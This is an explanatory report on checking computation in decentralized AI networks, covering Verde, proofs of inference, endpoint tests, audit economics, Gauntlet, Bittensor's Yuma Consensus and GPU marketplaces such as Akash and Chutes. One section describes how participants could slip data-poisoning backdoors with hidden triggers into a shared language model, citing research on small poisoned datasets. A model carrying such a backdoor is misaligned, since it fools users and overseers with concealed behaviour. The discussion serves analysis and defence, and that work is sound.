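
### Settling a dispute with one calculation

When two nodes report different results for a long training job, repeating the whole job to find out which is right would take a lot of computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how a referee can settle the dispute by repeating a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The method uses hashes, short codes computed from data. Two different sets of data almost never have the same hash, so the referee can compare huge files without downloading them.

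Suppose two nodes train the same model for 8,000 steps and end up with different weights:

1. Each node sends hashes of 20 saved versions of the model, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. The nodes repeat those 400 steps and send hashes for every 20 steps, then repeat the disputed 20 and send one for each step. The referee now knows the first step at which they disagreed.
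3. For that step, the nodes send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation that doesn't match.
4. If the nodes agree on the operation's inputs but not its output, the referee computes it and rejects the node that got it wrong.

The nodes repeat only about 5% of the training, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. If at least one node is honest, its result wins. If all the nodes submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee does not detect it. That could happen if one person owns them all, so free identities are a problem here too.

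Verde also needs the results from honest nodes to match to the last bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, it added 58% to inference time and 67% to training time on an A100, but 218% and 374% on an older T4. Inference with 8 billion weights took 98% longer. Since at least two nodes have to do every job, checked inference takes about three to four times as much GPU time as running the model once on an A100. RepOps worked only on one GPU at a time, so Verde couldn't have used it to check the eight-GPU nodes that trained Covenant-72B.

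### Cryptographic proofs and trusted chips

A node can use a cryptographic proof to convince others that a particular model produced an answer, without anyone running the model again. Until recently, these proofs took too much computation to be practical. Arun and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the task being proved. A year later, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Both papers were proposing alternatives to these proofs, and the overhead has since fallen a great deal.

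*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, was computed correctly. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. For 4,096 tokens, it takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents, compared with about 0.13 cents for the computation. For a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, the proof takes 17 to 21 times as long as the computation. These comparisons use Solberg's own inference program. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes about 90 times as long as the computation does on a faster standard program.

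The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, which doesn't matter for an open-weight model but would eventually expose a secret one. Anthropic's FlashProve makes zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true and are smaller, at about 19 megabytes. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time per GPU at about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU system needs to read the same text.

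Both systems avoid the rounding problem by proving the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's modified version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. With FlashProve-Next, Song tries to prove ordinary inference instead, by checking random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong every time and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because common cheats, such as using a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation.

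Trusted hardware avoids most of this overhead. Some data-centre GPUs can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying the program, using a key built into the chip. A customer who checks the signature still has to trust that the manufacturer has protected its keys and left no security flaws in the design. The guarantee is weaker on a stranger's machine than in a guarded data centre, because the stranger has physical access to the chip and could attack it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protects against. Sealed computing also requires particular GPUs, so it doesn't help a network meant to run on whatever hardware people own.

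### Testing an endpoint from outside

Customers often have access only to an endpoint, the web address that receives prompts and returns answers. They can still test whether it runs the stated model if they have their own copy of that model. Karvonen and colleagues describe two tests. Model Equality Testing sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the copy, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. For each prompt, the Rank-based Uniformity Test takes one answer from the endpoint and about 100 from the copy, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the others by how likely the copy was to write it. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. If the endpoint's answers cluster near one end of the ranking, it is probably running something else.

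These tests work without the provider's cooperation, but they require many answers and can't verify any single one. Song warns that they may miss a provider that uses the cheaper model for only a small share of requests. A provider that recognized the test prompts could also use the right model only for those. And a failed test doesn't prove fraud, since a software bug can change the answers too.

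### When cheating doesn't pay

Because most checks are expensive, networks usually check only some jobs and punish the cheats they find. Suppose cheating saves s on each job, the network audits a share p of jobs at random, and a node that it catches loses D. Honesty pays when

pD > s

If cheating saves a node $0.60 and the network audits 1 job in 100, the penalty must exceed $60 to deter cheating, or about $67 if audits detect only 90% of it. The node also must not know in advance which jobs the network will audit, or it will do only those properly. Lin and Zhang suggest choosing them with a public random number that appears only after the node has submitted its result.

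When anyone can create a new identity for free, a ban barely hurts a cheater, who can return under another name. The network can only penalize cheaters by taking money it already holds. It could require a $60 deposit from everyone, but this would exclude people who have a GPU and little money. Lin and Zhang instead propose holding back each payment for a period such as seven days and confiscating all of a node's unpaid earnings if it cheats.

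Suppose each job pays $0.60, and assume cautiously that cheating saves the whole amount. A node with 1,000 unpaid jobs has $600 to lose, so auditing slightly more than 1 job in 1,000 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. A newcomer with five unpaid jobs has $3 to lose, so the network must audit more than 1 in 5. Lin and Zhang calculate that an established node needs about one audit every three days, however busy it is. They calculate that each new identity needs 16 to 26 audits before it has built up a full week of unpaid earnings, so a cheater who changed names would face heavy auditing again.

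False accusations limit how well this can work. If honest operators won't accept losing more than 1% of their income to them, and audits catch 90% of cheating, then audits can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they examine. Holding payments for longer allows fewer audits, but it doesn't relax this limit because an honest operator loses more with each false accusation. Small differences between GPUs can cause false accusations, so they are an economic problem as well as a technical one.

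The calculation also assumes that cheaters only want to save on computing. *EigenAI* is partly about models that trade or settle prediction markets, where a single false answer could be worth far more than $60 to someone. And a person who wants to sabotage a model may be willing to lose money.

### Gauntlet

Gauntlet, the system that selected updates for Covenant-72B, checks whether participants' updates improve the model, not whether participants followed instructions. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They wanted participants to be free to find better methods or train on extra data. A check like Verde's would reject the results of either as wrong.

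A validator takes the shared weights θ and a participant's update Δ, and measures the loss L on a small sample of data D before and after applying a scaled-down version of the update:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here β sets how much of the update to apply. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

The scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator can't test everyone each time. In the first large run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion weights, the validator compared five participants per round. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank the participants it has just tested. It then updates a lasting rating for each one with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in games. A participant's rating rises when it does well against strong opponents.

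To catch copying, the validator assigns each participant some data to train on and computes the score twice, once on that data and once on random data. An update should help most on the data it came from. A copied update came from someone else's data, so it should help no more on the copier's assigned data than on random data, and over many rounds the copier's results average about zero. The validator multiplies this average by the rating, which leaves the copier with a low overall score. In the Covenant-72B run, a participant received a negative score if its update helped more on the random data than on its assigned data.

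Other checks take less compute, so the validator can run them on more participants. It checks whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's weights with its own to see whether their copy of the model is current. In the first run, each failure cut the multiplier by a quarter, so five in a row left less than a quarter of it. The reward formula also squared participants' scores, to encourage someone with ten GPUs to submit one good update instead of ten weak ones under different names.

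A very large update could still outweigh all the others, so the first run scaled every chosen update to the same size before combining them. Lidin and colleagues scaled the updates for Covenant-72B relative to their median size.

The first run lasted 20,000 rounds, and the finished model did about as well on three benchmarks as one the researchers trained conventionally. In simulations, Gauntlet gave a higher rating to a participant that trained on twice as much data and a lower one to a participant whose model was three rounds out of date. These results are good evidence that Gauntlet can reward effort and detect common faults, but neither simulation included anyone trying to harm the model.

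### Poisoned updates and backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. It is harder to detect than ordinary sabotage because the model otherwise works normally. Gauntlet measures loss on ordinary text, which will almost never contain an attacker's trigger. An attacker could therefore train properly on the assigned data, add some poisoned examples, and get a good score for an update that contains part of a backdoor.

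Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious participants, and that one bad update can get through before the validator lowers its sender's score. They add that many of the more sophisticated defences in the research literature slow training or require a lot of extra work.

Research on related kinds of training suggests that the risk is real. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that one participant in federated averaging could plant a backdoor in a single round by making its update large enough to outweigh everyone else's. Gauntlet's scaling prevents an update from dominating in this way, but an attacker could still try to build up a backdoor over many rounds. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million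 to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. That study poisoned the training data, not the updates, so it doesn't show how many dishonest nodes it would take to attack a network like Covenant-72B's.

Repeating the exact computation could catch a participant who secretly trained on poisoned examples, but it would not detect poisoned examples already in the shared dataset. Some earlier methods require less computation. In Proof-of-Learning, for example, trainers save versions of the model as they go, and a checker repeats only the stretches in which the weights changed most. Arun and colleagues note that researchers have since found many practical attacks on such methods.

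### How trustless is "trustless"?

Every check on the work done in these networks relies on someone or something other than the people who supply the computing power. Developers often call the networks "trustless", meaning that users don't have to trust those suppliers.

| Check | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|
| Random audits | The auditors, and whoever holds the payments |
| Token-DiFR and TOPLOC | A checker with the weights and the prompt |
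| Verde | The referee, and at least one of the nodes |
| Cryptographic proofs | The mathematics, the software that checks the proof, and the source of the model's published fingerprint |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer, and anyone who can physically reach the chip |
| Endpoint tests | Whoever runs the reference copy |
| Gauntlet | The validator |

Cryptographic proofs come closest to full verification because anyone can check them, but generating them still takes too much computation for most inference and far too much for training a large model.

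In Gauntlet's first run, several validators could score participants, but the one with the most stake supplied the list of chosen contributors and told newcomers where to find the current model. The researchers chose this design for simplicity and say that later versions could distribute these tasks. In the Pluralis-8B run, which Avraham and colleagues also describe as trustless, a single program called the Authorizer admitted every node and checked that each was running the approved software.

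Lin and Zhang acknowledge, more openly than most, that in their design one operator may at first assign the jobs, judge the audits and hold the payments. The operator would hand over these powers one at a time. Until then, a node could use signed receipts and a public log to prove that the operator owed it money, but would still depend on the operator to pay.

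## Paying participants in tokens: Bittensor

Petals had no money to pay its volunteers, and so no payment to withhold if they cheated. A marketplace pays computer owners with customers' money, so owners without customers earn nothing. Bittensor pays its participants with tokens that it creates, so it can pay for work before anyone wants to buy the result. Bitcoin has paid its participants with newly created coins since 2009. Bittensor's developers hope that the same kind of reward will attract cheap, unused computers from around the world.

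Existing token holders are in effect paying the workers, because every new token reduces their share of the total. GPU owners have to pay for electricity in ordinary money, so the tokens only help them while investors are willing to buy.

### Who does what

Bittensor has its own blockchain, Subtensor, which records who owns what and calculates everyone's pay. Its main token is TAO. As with Bitcoin, there can never be more than 21 million. The AI work happens in the subnets, away from the blockchain, which only receives scores. Each subnet has four kinds of participants:

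- The owner sets the task and the scoring rules.
- Miners do the task, such as answering prompts or training a model.
- Validators test the miners and score them.
- Delegators add their tokens to a validator's stake and share its income.

Since February 2025, each subnet has paid its participants in its own token, called alpha. A young subnet creates one alpha for them every 12 seconds, or 360 in a standard pay period of 72 minutes. By default, 18% (64.8 alpha) goes to the owner, 41% (147.6) to the miners, and 41% to the validators and delegators. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* lists an October 2026 change that lets owners choose a different split, as long as miners get at least 33%, validators at most 50% and the owner at most 33%.

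A validator keeps a commission and divides the rest among its delegators in proportion to their stake. If a validator earns 100 alpha and keeps 18%, a delegator who supplied a tenth of its stake gets 8.2 alpha.

### Yuma Consensus

A storage network can use a cryptographic proof to check that a participant still has a file, but no such proof can show that one chatbot's answer is better than another's. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains that this makes it hard to tell an honest difference of opinion from a group of validators favouring their own miners. Bittensor weights each validator's scores by its stake, because if every validator had one vote, one person could pose as hundreds of validators.

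Each validator i has a share Sᵢ of the stake and divides a total score of 1 among the miners. Wᵢⱼ is the part it gives to miner j. The blockchain then calculates a ceiling for each miner:

Cⱼ = the highest w for which Σᵢ Sᵢ[Wᵢⱼ ≥ w] ≥ κ

The square brackets equal 1 if the validator's score is at least w and 0 if it isn't, and κ is normally 0.5. The ceiling is therefore the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. The blockchain cuts any higher score down to the ceiling and adds up the results:

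W̄ᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ)

Rⱼ = Σᵢ SᵢW̄ᵢⱼ

A miner's share of the miners' pay is its total, Rⱼ, divided by the sum of all the miners' totals.

Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Validators with only 40% of the stake gave a score as high as 0.9, but validators with 75% gave at least 0.5. The ceiling is therefore 0.5, and the first validator's score is lowered from 0.9 to 0.5. The miner's total is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.475, compared with 0.635 without the ceiling.

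Generosity also costs the validator money. For each miner, the blockchain divides credit among the validators in proportion to SᵢW̄ᵢⱼ. In this example, the first validator gets 42% of the credit, although it would have got 57% without the ceiling. The third validator has 25% of the stake but gets only 21% of the credit, because it scored the miner below the ceiling. The credit also builds up slowly:

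new credit = 0.1 × this period's credit + 0.9 × old credit

For each miner, a validator earns its credit for that miner multiplied by the miner's share of the pay. A validator that recognises a good miner early has already built up credit by the time the other validators raise their scores.

If the first validator instead has 55% of the stake and the other two have 25% and 20%, the first validator's score of 0.9 has majority support on its own, so the ceiling is 0.9. The other two can still lower the miner's total to 0.70, but they can't limit the first validator's score.

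A dishonest majority holder could set up its own miner, score it 1 and score every other miner 0. This would cap the other miners' scores at 0, whatever scores the remaining validators gave them. The majority holder would receive all the miners' pay through its own miner and, eventually, all the validators' pay, because no other validator would have credit for that miner. With the default split, this is up to 82% of the subnet's new tokens.

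Bittensor's developers acknowledge that the network needs an honest majority. Even an honest majority can lose power if validators often disagree for innocent reasons, because cheating is then harder to detect. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators had 60% of the stake. When their scores agreed perfectly, they kept that share as long as honest miners did 60% of the useful work. When the scores varied by 40% around their average, honest miners had to do 73%, so a colluding group could gain power while doing little more than a quarter of the work. In *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, Luus, Steeves and colleagues likewise report a possible attack that needs 40% of the stake and 25% of the useful work.

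Bittensor is also planning a system called Null Consensus, which subnets could choose to use. The validator with the most stake would decide what miners earn, even if it held less than a majority of the stake.

### Competing for new TAO

Yuma Consensus divides pay within a subnet, while a separate rule sets how much new TAO each subnet receives. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators on the whole network set these amounts by scoring the subnets. An upgrade called Dynamic TAO then replaced their scores with market prices.

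Each subnet has a pool of TAO and alpha where anyone can swap one for the other. In the simplest case, the price of alpha is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the amount of alpha, and a trade leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 TAO and 10,000 alpha, so one alpha costs 0.1 TAO. Someone who puts in 100 TAO can take out about 909 alpha, which raises the price to 0.121. Under the new rule, a subnet with a higher alpha price received more new TAO. This TAO goes into the pool or is used to buy alpha from it, and either way miners can more easily sell the alpha they earn without the price collapsing.

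Investors could now move money away from a subnet they thought was useless. But TAO Daily's *dTAO Demystified* explains that a team could push up the price of its own token and collect new TAO while the price was high. Bittensor has changed the rule several times since, according to Taostats' *How emission is determined*.

| Period | What decided a subnet's share | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 February 2025 | Scores from the 64 largest validators | A few large holders had control |
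| February to November 2025 | Average price of its token | Teams could inflate the price |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | TAO that investors put in, minus TAO they took out | Measured investment, not use |
| From 23 June 2026 | Average price, reduced if the subnet withheld miners' pay | Unused subnets still earned TAO |
| From 27 July 2026 | The same, with a penalty for low-priced subnets | Favours subnets that are already popular with investors |

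The total amount of new TAO also fell in December 2025, when Bittensor's first halving cut it from 1 to 0.5 every 12 seconds, or from 7,200 to 3,600 a day. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the next halving will come when the total issued reaches 15.75 million TAO. At the end of July 2026, the total was just over 11 million.

The July 2026 penalty, called the emission gate, multiplies a subnet's share s by:

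s³ / (s³ + θ³)

By default, θ is now the 32nd-largest share. A subnet at θ keeps half of its share, one at twice θ keeps 89%, and one at half θ keeps 11%. The blockchain then scales up the reduced shares so that they add up to 100%. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) calculates that the gate would raise the top eight subnets' part of the new TAO from 32.8% to 52.7%. On the day the gate took effect, the inference subnet Chutes alone received about 16.6%, according to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)*.

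The developers introduced the gate because even unused subnets were collecting new TAO, which made the limited number of subnet slots valuable. A slot cost about 1,300 TAO, or $245,000 at the July price, and new teams often had to borrow to buy one. The gate should make an idle slot nearly worthless, but it still relies on token buyers to recognise which subnets are useful.

So many changes in 18 months make it hard to plan hardware investments around Bittensor's rewards. Participants also had no binding vote on them, because major changes still went through an administrative key in June 2026, according to Bittensor's *Governance Plan*.

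### Who holds the stake

If one holder can control a subnet with half of its stake, the distribution of that stake matters a lot. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that then existed. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets together held a majority, which would be fewer than ten wallets in a subnet of 1,000.

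Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their data end the day before Dynamic TAO began and so can't show how concentrated the stake is now.

Counting wallets this way somewhat overstates the concentration. Most wallets belonged to miners, who don't need a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. A validator's stake can also include tokens from many delegators, who can move them elsewhere, though the validator decides the scores until they do. But one person may own several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher than the figures suggest. Concentration was lower in larger and older subnets.

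Lui and Sun also measured how strongly pay correlated with stake and performance. A correlation of 1 means two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| | Stake and pay | Performance and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. For validators, this partly follows from the rules, since the formula for their pay includes their stake. The result for miners is more surprising because their own stake isn't in the formula. One possible explanation is that miners who earn a lot leave their tokens staked, so high pay causes high stake rather than the reverse.

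The measure of miners' performance is also weak. Lui and Sun used "trust", which is a miner's total score after Yuma Consensus has cut the high scores, divided by its total before. This measures validators' agreement about a miner rather than the miner's quality. If every validator gave a bad miner the same tiny score, the miner would have perfect trust and very low pay. The low correlations are therefore poor evidence that Bittensor fails to reward good miners. The evidence that a few wallets could control most subnets is much stronger.

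To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun suggest counting each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the proportion of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could easily avoid the cap by splitting its stake among many wallets.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study since Dynamic TAO, but newer figures suggest that large holders still matter. Holders can stake TAO on the "root" network, which has no AI task of its own. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) reports that in July 2026 root held 5.4 million TAO, or 48.7% of all TAO ever issued. When validators score miners in any subnet, each TAO staked on root counts as 0.18 alpha. All the root stake together would have about 14% of the voting power in a subnet with 5.9 million alpha, but about 90% in a new subnet with 100,000 alpha, so validators with a lot of root stake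 could decide which miners get paid in the new subnet.

The same announcement says root has "monopolies", because delegators choose validators that are already large. Bittensor responded by letting new validators join root without stake and making validators compete on how well they invest their delegators' earnings. This may well spread the stake more widely, but skill at picking investments doesn't make someone good at judging AI models. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* reported in September 2026 that one company, Yuma, had more than $200 million staked. (Yuma belongs to the crypto investor DCG and shares its name with the consensus rule.) At July prices, all staked TAO was worth about $1.4 billion.

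The best argument in Bittensor's defence is that large holders have the most to lose. If a majority holder paid only its own miners, the useful miners would leave, investors would sell the subnet's token, and the holder's stake would lose value. This probably deters open theft by holders who plan to keep their stake, but it is less likely to deter those who can sell quickly or who favour their own miners only slightly.

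### Copied scores and gamed tests

Validators pay to test miners, but they can read one another's scores for free on the public blockchain. In *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, reported that some validators did no testing, copied other validators' scores and earned at least as much as honest ones. Yuma Consensus encourages copying because a validator usually earns the most by matching the consensus, and a copier knows the latest consensus exactly.

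Opentensor's solution is for validators to publish a hash of their scores combined with a random number, then reveal the scores later. The hash prevents validators from changing their scores afterwards. It also hides the scores until the reveal, so a copier has only old scores to copy.

This works only if old scores are often wrong. If submitting outdated scores costs a validator 10 tokens and the right scores change in half of all rounds, a copier loses 5 tokens per round on average. Honest testing then pays only if it costs less than 5 tokens per round. If the same miners stay on top for months, the copier loses almost nothing. Opentensor's proof covers tasks like weather prediction, where the right answer eventually becomes known. For tasks like image generation, the paper proposes comparing validators' reports with one another.

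Copying also weakens the main safeguard in Yuma Consensus. If one validator tests the miners and the rest copy its scores, a majority of the stake supports those scores even though no other validator has checked them.

Even hard-working validators can reward only what they measure. If they keep using the same questions, a miner can train a model to answer those questions and little else. As with endpoint tests, a miner that recognises the test prompts can use its best model only for them. A badly designed test can waste tokens even if nobody breaks a rule, so the subnet's owner has to keep improving the tests, as Lidin and colleagues did with Gauntlet.

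While the investment-based rule was in force, Bittensor stopped giving new TAO to more than 50 subnets that paid no miners or had no working code, according to *Bittensor Cleans House*. In July 2026, 77 of the 128 subnets were earning TAO.

A subnet can avoid the problem of artificial tests by paying only for work that customers use. BlockMachine does this and destroys the rest of the miners' pay. TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week* explains that the proportion destroyed therefore shows how much real demand the subnet has. But since June 2026, Bittensor has reduced a subnet's share of new TAO if it withholds miners' pay by sending it to the owner's account. The rule is meant to stop owners from running subnets that pay no one, but it also penalizes subnets that use this method to destroy pay for unused work when demand is low.

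### Subsidy and revenue

Paying customers are better evidence that a subnet's output is useful than scores or token prices, but Bittensor's rules have never measured customer spending directly. TAO Daily's *Understanding the New Bittensor Emission Rules* notes that the investment-based rule counted staked TAO, not customer revenue, although a subnet could use its revenue to buy and stake TAO. The present rule has the same limitation. A subnet with many customers can raise its token's price by using their payments to buy alpha, but a rich investor can also raise the price by buying alpha.

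*Root Reborn* puts miners' pay in July 2026 at $414,000 a day, or about $151 million a year. Customers would have to spend that much every year to replace the subsidy to miners alone. The announcement also reports $156 million of "protocol revenue" since February 2025. This is the share of the subnets' new tokens that went to people with TAO staked on root, which is a transfer from other token holders rather than income from selling AI.

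Root stakers were earning 6.6% a year in July, but the total supply of TAO was growing by almost 12% a year, at 3,600 new TAO a day. Even if a root staker reinvested everything, their share of all TAO would shrink by nearly 5% a year. They would come out ahead only if the price rose enough to make up for this.

The subsidy is also unpredictable for miners. If the price of TAO halves, the value of their pay halves too, but their electricity bills stay the same. Each halving of the rate at which new TAO is issued has a similar effect unless the price rises.

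A subsidy can be worthwhile. Many startups sell below cost while they look for customers, and some useful work never has a paying customer. Participants in the Covenant-72B run earned tokens for training a model that anyone can now download for free. Few would probably have supplied eight B200s for weeks unpaid. As long as investors keep buying the token, it can finance public goods like this model.

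Bittensor's next planned upgrade would connect the token more closely to sales. Customers would destroy a subnet's alpha to get service credits priced in dollars. If many customers bought alpha for this purpose, they would support its price through demand for the service rather than speculation.

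## Renting scattered GPUs and buying model output from them

Customers of Bittensor's subnets and of ordinary GPU marketplaces can either rent a machine or buy the output of a model that someone else has set up. On a rented machine, they can run any software and any model they like. To buy output, they send prompts to an endpoint and usually pay per token.

### One rental on Akash

Akash is an open marketplace for servers, with its own blockchain and a token called AKT. Its customers rent space for a container, a package that holds a program and everything the program needs to run. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* (2026) traces a rental from specification to lease, which goes roughly like this:

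1. The customer writes a specification that names the container, the type of GPU, the memory and a maximum price. They also lock a deposit in escrow, an account that the blockchain controls.
2. The blockchain publishes the specification as an order, and providers with suitable hardware bid for it.
3. The customer picks a bid, which doesn't have to be the cheapest. The blockchain records the agreement as a lease.
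4. The customer sends the details of the container to the provider, which starts it.
5. The escrow account pays the provider bit by bit while the lease is open. When the customer closes the lease, they get back whatever is left.

Because the payments are gradual, neither side has to trust the other with much money at once. Basis Desk's *Tokenized GPU Compute Markets, Explained* (2026) describes the same arrangement in similar marketplaces, where a customer keeps the unspent balance if a provider goes offline. Customers may still lose whatever work was on the machine.

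Akash customers used to pay in a digital dollar, which kept prices stable but gave nobody a reason to buy AKT, the network's own token. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) describes the system that replaced this in March 2026. The network uses the customer's payment to buy AKT on the open market, then destroys those tokens. In their place it creates ACT, a dollar-priced token that nobody can trade, and pays the provider with it. The provider can exchange the ACT for newly created AKT at the current price.

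If a customer pays $100 when AKT costs $0.50, the network destroys 200 AKT. If the price has risen to $0.625 when the provider exchanges its ACT, the network creates 160 AKT, and the total supply shrinks by 40. If the price has fallen to $0.40, the network creates 250 AKT, and the supply grows by 50. A workload therefore reduces the supply only if the price rises before the provider's exchange, although Javed, writing for Akash, calls every workload "a deflationary event".

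Akash's blockchain handles orders and payments but doesn't run customers' computing jobs, so Akash can replace it without moving any GPUs. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026) reports that a proposal to switch to the Solana blockchain passed with 97% approval.

### A small market in a GPU shortage

Akash is much smaller than its publicity suggests. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarizes figures from the research firm Messari for the first quarter of 2026. On average, Akash had 58 active providers, and customers were using 84 of its 334 GPUs. INTELLECT-1 alone used up to 112 GPUs. Messari puts the share in use at 33.7%, although 84 out of 334 is 25%, possibly because it averaged daily percentages.

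Other sources give higher figures. Akash Network claims more than 1,000 GPUs and 60% average use in a review of 2025, BlockEden.xyz (2026) puts use above 80%, and DEXTools counts 200 to 300 providers. But a snapshot from 23 June 2026 in indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* is much closer to Messari's numbers, with 61 providers and 119 of 249 GPUs in use.

Akash's income from leases also fell, from $851,700 in the third quarter of 2025 to $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026. The number of new leases rose over the winter, so customers were mostly renting smaller or cheaper machines for less time. Even if all the income had come from GPUs, it would have averaged only about $1.40 an hour for each GPU in use, or 35 cents for each GPU available.

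This happened while GPUs were scarce elsewhere. SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that half of the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s in 2026 had sold out. Akash's GPU capacity more than halved in one quarter, probably partly because owners could earn more elsewhere. Many of the customers who were short of GPUs needed dozens in one building with fast links between them, and single GPUs at scattered sites are a poor substitute.

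### Who owns the machines

Most of Akash's providers have been data-centre operators. In February 2026, Akash (2026) announced Homenode, a trial for people with an RTX 4090 or 5090 at home, but it was still in early testing that spring.

Other marketplaces have a different mix of suppliers. Vast.ai lists machines from both individuals and data centres, and its cheapest rentals are interruptible, so another customer can take over the machine by bidding more. io.net, which had to remove fake GPUs in 2024, also has both professional and smaller suppliers. Hyperbolic sells spare capacity from about 30 "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026) reports the company's claim that about $200 million of GPU capacity connects to its software each year. For comparison, Akash's customers were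 spending at a rate of about $1 million a year in early 2026.

Darkbloom, run by Eigen Labs, is close to the original idea of using idle home computers. It runs models on privately owned Macs and sells the output. Eigen Labs' *Cost-efficient private AI inference* argues that this is cheap because the owners have already paid for their Macs and cover little more than electricity. Eigen Labs says Darkbloom costs about 50% less than typical providers. The service is still in public alpha, and Mac owners currently keep all the income, so its prices don't yet have to cover the cost of running it.

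Akash claims that inference costs 70–85% less on its network than on Amazon's SageMaker. SageMaker is a managed service, so this figure doesn't compare rents for the same GPU. Amazon does some of the work that an Akash customer has to do, such as replacing a machine that fails.

AkashGuard, a program that checks a customer's services every 30 seconds, won third prize at an Akash hackathon in February. If a service fails, the program can close the lease, accept another provider's bid and start a replacement. Javed argues that scattered homes make Akash resilient, since nodes in Seoul and Frankfurt would keep running if someone attacked a data centre in the Middle East. The network might survive such an attack, but a customer whose only container was in that data centre would lose it.

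The review site Own Your Mind also warns that Akash's providers could inspect the containers they host. In July 2026 Akash announced that customers could ask for trusted hardware to prevent this. Simplify's *Akash Network*, which reposts the announcement, adds that asking for such hardware doesn't prove the provider is using it. Akash was still developing the tools to check whether providers were using it.

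### From a prompt to a GPU on Chutes

Chutes is the Bittensor subnet with the most revenue from customers. A team called Rayon Labs runs it. Customers don't choose a machine, and they have no need to know who owns the one that answers them. A request works like this:

1. The customer's program sends the prompt to a web address, with a key that identifies the customer's account. The address is the same for every model, and Chutes accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so most existing software needs only a new address and key.
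2. Chutes passes the request to a miner whose GPUs have already loaded the model.
3. Trusted hardware in the miner's machine decrypts the prompt, and the model generates an answer.
4. The answer goes back to the customer, and Chutes charges the account, which the customer can top up by card or in TAO.

As on other subnets, validators score the miners separately.

A Chutes miner runs the whole model on its own GPUs, so activations don't have to cross the internet for every token, as they do in Petals. The customer's prompt travels a little further, but only once, so in principle Chutes can be about as fast as any other provider with the same hardware.

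Chutes can also offer much better models than Petals ever did. Chutes' *Pricing* listed ten featured models in autumn 2026, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. All are open-weight, because miners can't run a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

Akash has a similar service called AkashML, and Targon, another Bittensor subnet, also sells computing on trusted hardware.

### How much Chutes sells

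In April 2026, Own Your Mind's *Chutes* compared the Chutes team's claim to process 160 billion tokens a day with OpenRouter's figure for Chutes, which was only about 6.8 billion. OpenRouter gives customers one address for many providers and publishes how much traffic each one handles. Chutes' traffic there had peaked at about 42 billion tokens a day on 7 February.

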